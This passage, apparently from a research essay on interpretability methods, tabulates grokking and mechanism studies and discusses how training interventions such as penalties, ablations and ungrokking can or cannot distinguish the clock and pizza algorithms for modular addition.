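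| Muşat and colleagues | Waiting time grows with the square of context length | Derived from theory | Change the context length | Accounts with a different growth rate, in the simplified setting | Accounts with the same growth rate |
| Chen and colleagues | Without syntactic attention, grammar suffers | The direction, but not the size | Penalize or reward syntactic attention | Syntactic attention is a mere side effect | Linked words matter for reasons other than syntax |
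| Nikankin and colleagues | Removing matching heuristics ruins accuracy at every checkpoint | The rule for choosing neurons, yes | None on training; ablation at checkpoints | A different main mechanism after step 23,000 | Fourier description of the same neurons |

Ungrokking was probably the riskiest of the confirmed predictions, because hardly anyone would have expected it without the theory. But it tested an account of why networks generalize, so a failed prediction would not have been evidence against any claim about which algorithm they learn.

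### When an intervention affects two mechanisms alike

Changing how a model is trained shows what effect the change has, but the result favours one mechanism over another only if the two would respond differently. The clock and pizza algorithms both need an embedding that places the numbers on circles, so anything that helps the circles form should speed up both. If we used the clock to predict faster grokking and then observed it, the likelihood ratio between the clock and the pizza would still be close to 1, so this would not be a severe test of the clock in Mayo's sense.

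A network can also learn a substitute for whatever the intervention removes. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, for example, their transformers learned the pizza algorithm instead of the clock. This shows that transformers can add without multiplication by attention, but not that ordinary transformers do. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, each of the eight heads could learn the task alone, although one head dominated in the full network.

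Interventions may also cause harm for reasons unrelated to the hypothesized mechanism. Chen and colleagues got their worst models when they stopped suppressing syntactic attention around step 6,000, while the models were learning the alternative strategy. Stopping well before or after that did less damage. If they had tried only that point, they might have overestimated how much the model needs syntactic attention early in training.

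A better test would interfere with something that only one of the mechanisms uses. To compare the clock and the pizza, we could penalize waves at doubled frequencies in the logits. An ideal clock network has no such waves, so the penalty should be close to zero once the network has stopped relying on stored answers. An ideal pizza network has them, so it would have to compensate with accompanying pizzas or learn another algorithm. The penalty could cover every frequency, so we wouldn't need to know the key ones in advance. To measure how much of any delay comes from having a penalty at all, we could train a second group of networks with a similar penalty on waves that neither algorithm uses.

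Ungrokking could also test how networks memorize. Varma and colleagues mention that a network may store one answer for both (a, b) and (b, a), or may store the two separately. Suppose the efficiency of memorizing depends only on the number of stored answers. We could then compare subsets that contain both orders of every pair with subsets of the same size that contain only one order. The critical size should be about twice as large for the first kind of subset if the network stores one answer for both orders, and the same for both kinds if it stores them separately.
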